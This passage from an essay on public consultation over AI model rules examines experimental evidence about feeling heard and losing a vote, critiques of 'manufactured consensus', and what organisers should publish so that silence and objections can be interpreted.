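The interview made people feel considerably more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but did not significantly increase their trust in the decision. It also seemed to weaken the map's effect on trust, which was estimated at only about 0.18 among people who had done the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. If that is right, a developer that asks people for detailed opinions and then overrules them may need to explain its decision more carefully than one that never asked.

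In follow-up conversations, several participants wanted more than a tally. One complained that "because the majority of people supported this" is not a reason. Another was willing to respect a result but expected to be able to protest it. These comments suggest that people who lose care about reasons and a way to appeal, though the experiment tested neither.

The study was small, covered only people who lost, and could not separate the effect of the recordings from that of the map. Nobody had to live with the decisions, so participants could say they would comply without having to do so. People might also react differently to rules for an AI system than to a minimum wage.

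Staging the results was a reasonable way to study how people respond to losing, but it also shows why acceptance cannot prove that a process is legitimate. The map increased people's trust in results that the researchers had fixed in advance. One participant correctly suspected that the vote percentages were not real, but the recordings were genuine, and hearing their own among the profiles reassured them. A developer could use the same kind of display to make people trust a decision its staff had already made.

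### Participation as endorsement

Critics of public consultation worry about this use of it. In a 1969 article on citizen participation, which Mahajan cites, Sherry Arnstein treats consultation that gives people no power over the outcome as a token gesture. Mahajan uses the term "manufactured consensus" for a process that looks participatory but filters out dissent. On this view, a poor consultation can be worse than none, because a company that writes its rules alone is clearly responsible for them, while one that has surveyed a thousand people can answer its critics by saying that the public had its say.

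The experiment gives these critics some support. People who were interviewed felt more heard, although nothing they said could have changed the result. A developer that judged its consultation by how participants felt afterwards could therefore consider it a success even if it ignored all of them.

The usual reply is that imperfect input is better than none. Jauhar and colleagues, from an Indian legal think tank and a university centre for responsible AI, argue that participation makes AI development fairer and gives developers information they would otherwise lack. For example, the former prisoners' warning about calling a parole officer before a lawyer was useful whether or not they represented anyone else, and a developer that waited for a perfect sample might never have received it.

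Mahajan's audit also supports the reply. Mahajan could do it only because Canada had published the individual responses, and he calls the consultation one of the most ambitious and transparent on AI policy so far. A government that published only its own summary would have avoided the embarrassment. If critics attack the most open consultations hardest, they therefore risk teaching other organisers to publish less.

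The reply is a good reason to ask people, but it does not justify presenting their answers as approval. A developer can use a comment to improve a principle without suggesting that the commenter, let alone the public, endorses the constitution. OpenAI could have reported that participants mostly preferred the answers its model identified as required by the Spec. That would have been accurate, though less impressive than saying they "largely agree with the Spec". The words "so agreed" caused a similar problem at the WTO.

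A developer that doesn't claim that people approved its rules avoids misleading anyone, but it still has to explain why people should accept them. It can point to its reasons, to tests of how the model behaves and to ways for outsiders to get mistakes corrected. If all of these are good, the rules may deserve acceptance even though most people have never heard of them. The absence of objections strengthens that case only if people who disagreed would have said so and the developer would have reported their objections.

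### What a process would have to publish

Readers can interpret silence only if they know how it arose. An organiser should therefore decide before the process starts how each kind of silence will count, and afterwards publish what is known about how the silence arose.

| What to publish | What it lets readers check |
|---|---|
| Invitations: how many people received one, how the organiser chose them, and how many it screened out or never heard from | Whether an affected group had any chance to take part |
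| Exposure: how many people saw each principle, in which wording | Whether "no objections" means that people approved or that few of them looked |
| Passes: the number for each principle, and for each group where that is safe | Whether people were unsure, or one group held back |
| Drop-outs: how many people left, after which item, and how they had voted until then | Whether people left because they disliked what they saw |
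| Objections: each one, including those that moderators removed, with the answer and the name of the body that gave it | Whether the organiser dealt with an objection or only omitted it |
| The final text: how many participants saw it, and how many said yes, no or nothing | Whether people accept the result or only contributed to a draft |

Most of this takes little extra work, since online tools already record votes and what each participant was shown. Answering every objection takes more, but an organiser can group comments that make the same point and reply once. Mahajan has released a free tool that checks a summary against the responses behind it, shows which groups the summary covers badly, and lets participants see whether it reflects what they wrote. OpenAI has published its participants' rankings and reasons, so outsiders could already run a similar check on its proposed changes.

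Organisers may try to raise the coverage score without taking any of the criticism seriously, for example by copying a phrase from each cluster. Detailed figures can also expose people. If only six former prisoners saw a principle, publishing how they voted might identify them to someone who knows they took part. An organiser can publish "fewer than ten" and let an independent auditor see the exact numbers.

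Consider again the draft principle that a model should tell people on parole to report any problem to their parole officer at once. Of 1,000 participants, 140 see it, 120 agree, 20 pass and nobody disagrees. The developer could truthfully announce that there were no objections. The full record might show that 34 of the 40 former prisoners among the participants never saw the principle and that the other six all passed. An auditor who saw those figures would ask the developer, before training a model on the principle, to show it to the 34 and to ask the six in confidence why they had passed.
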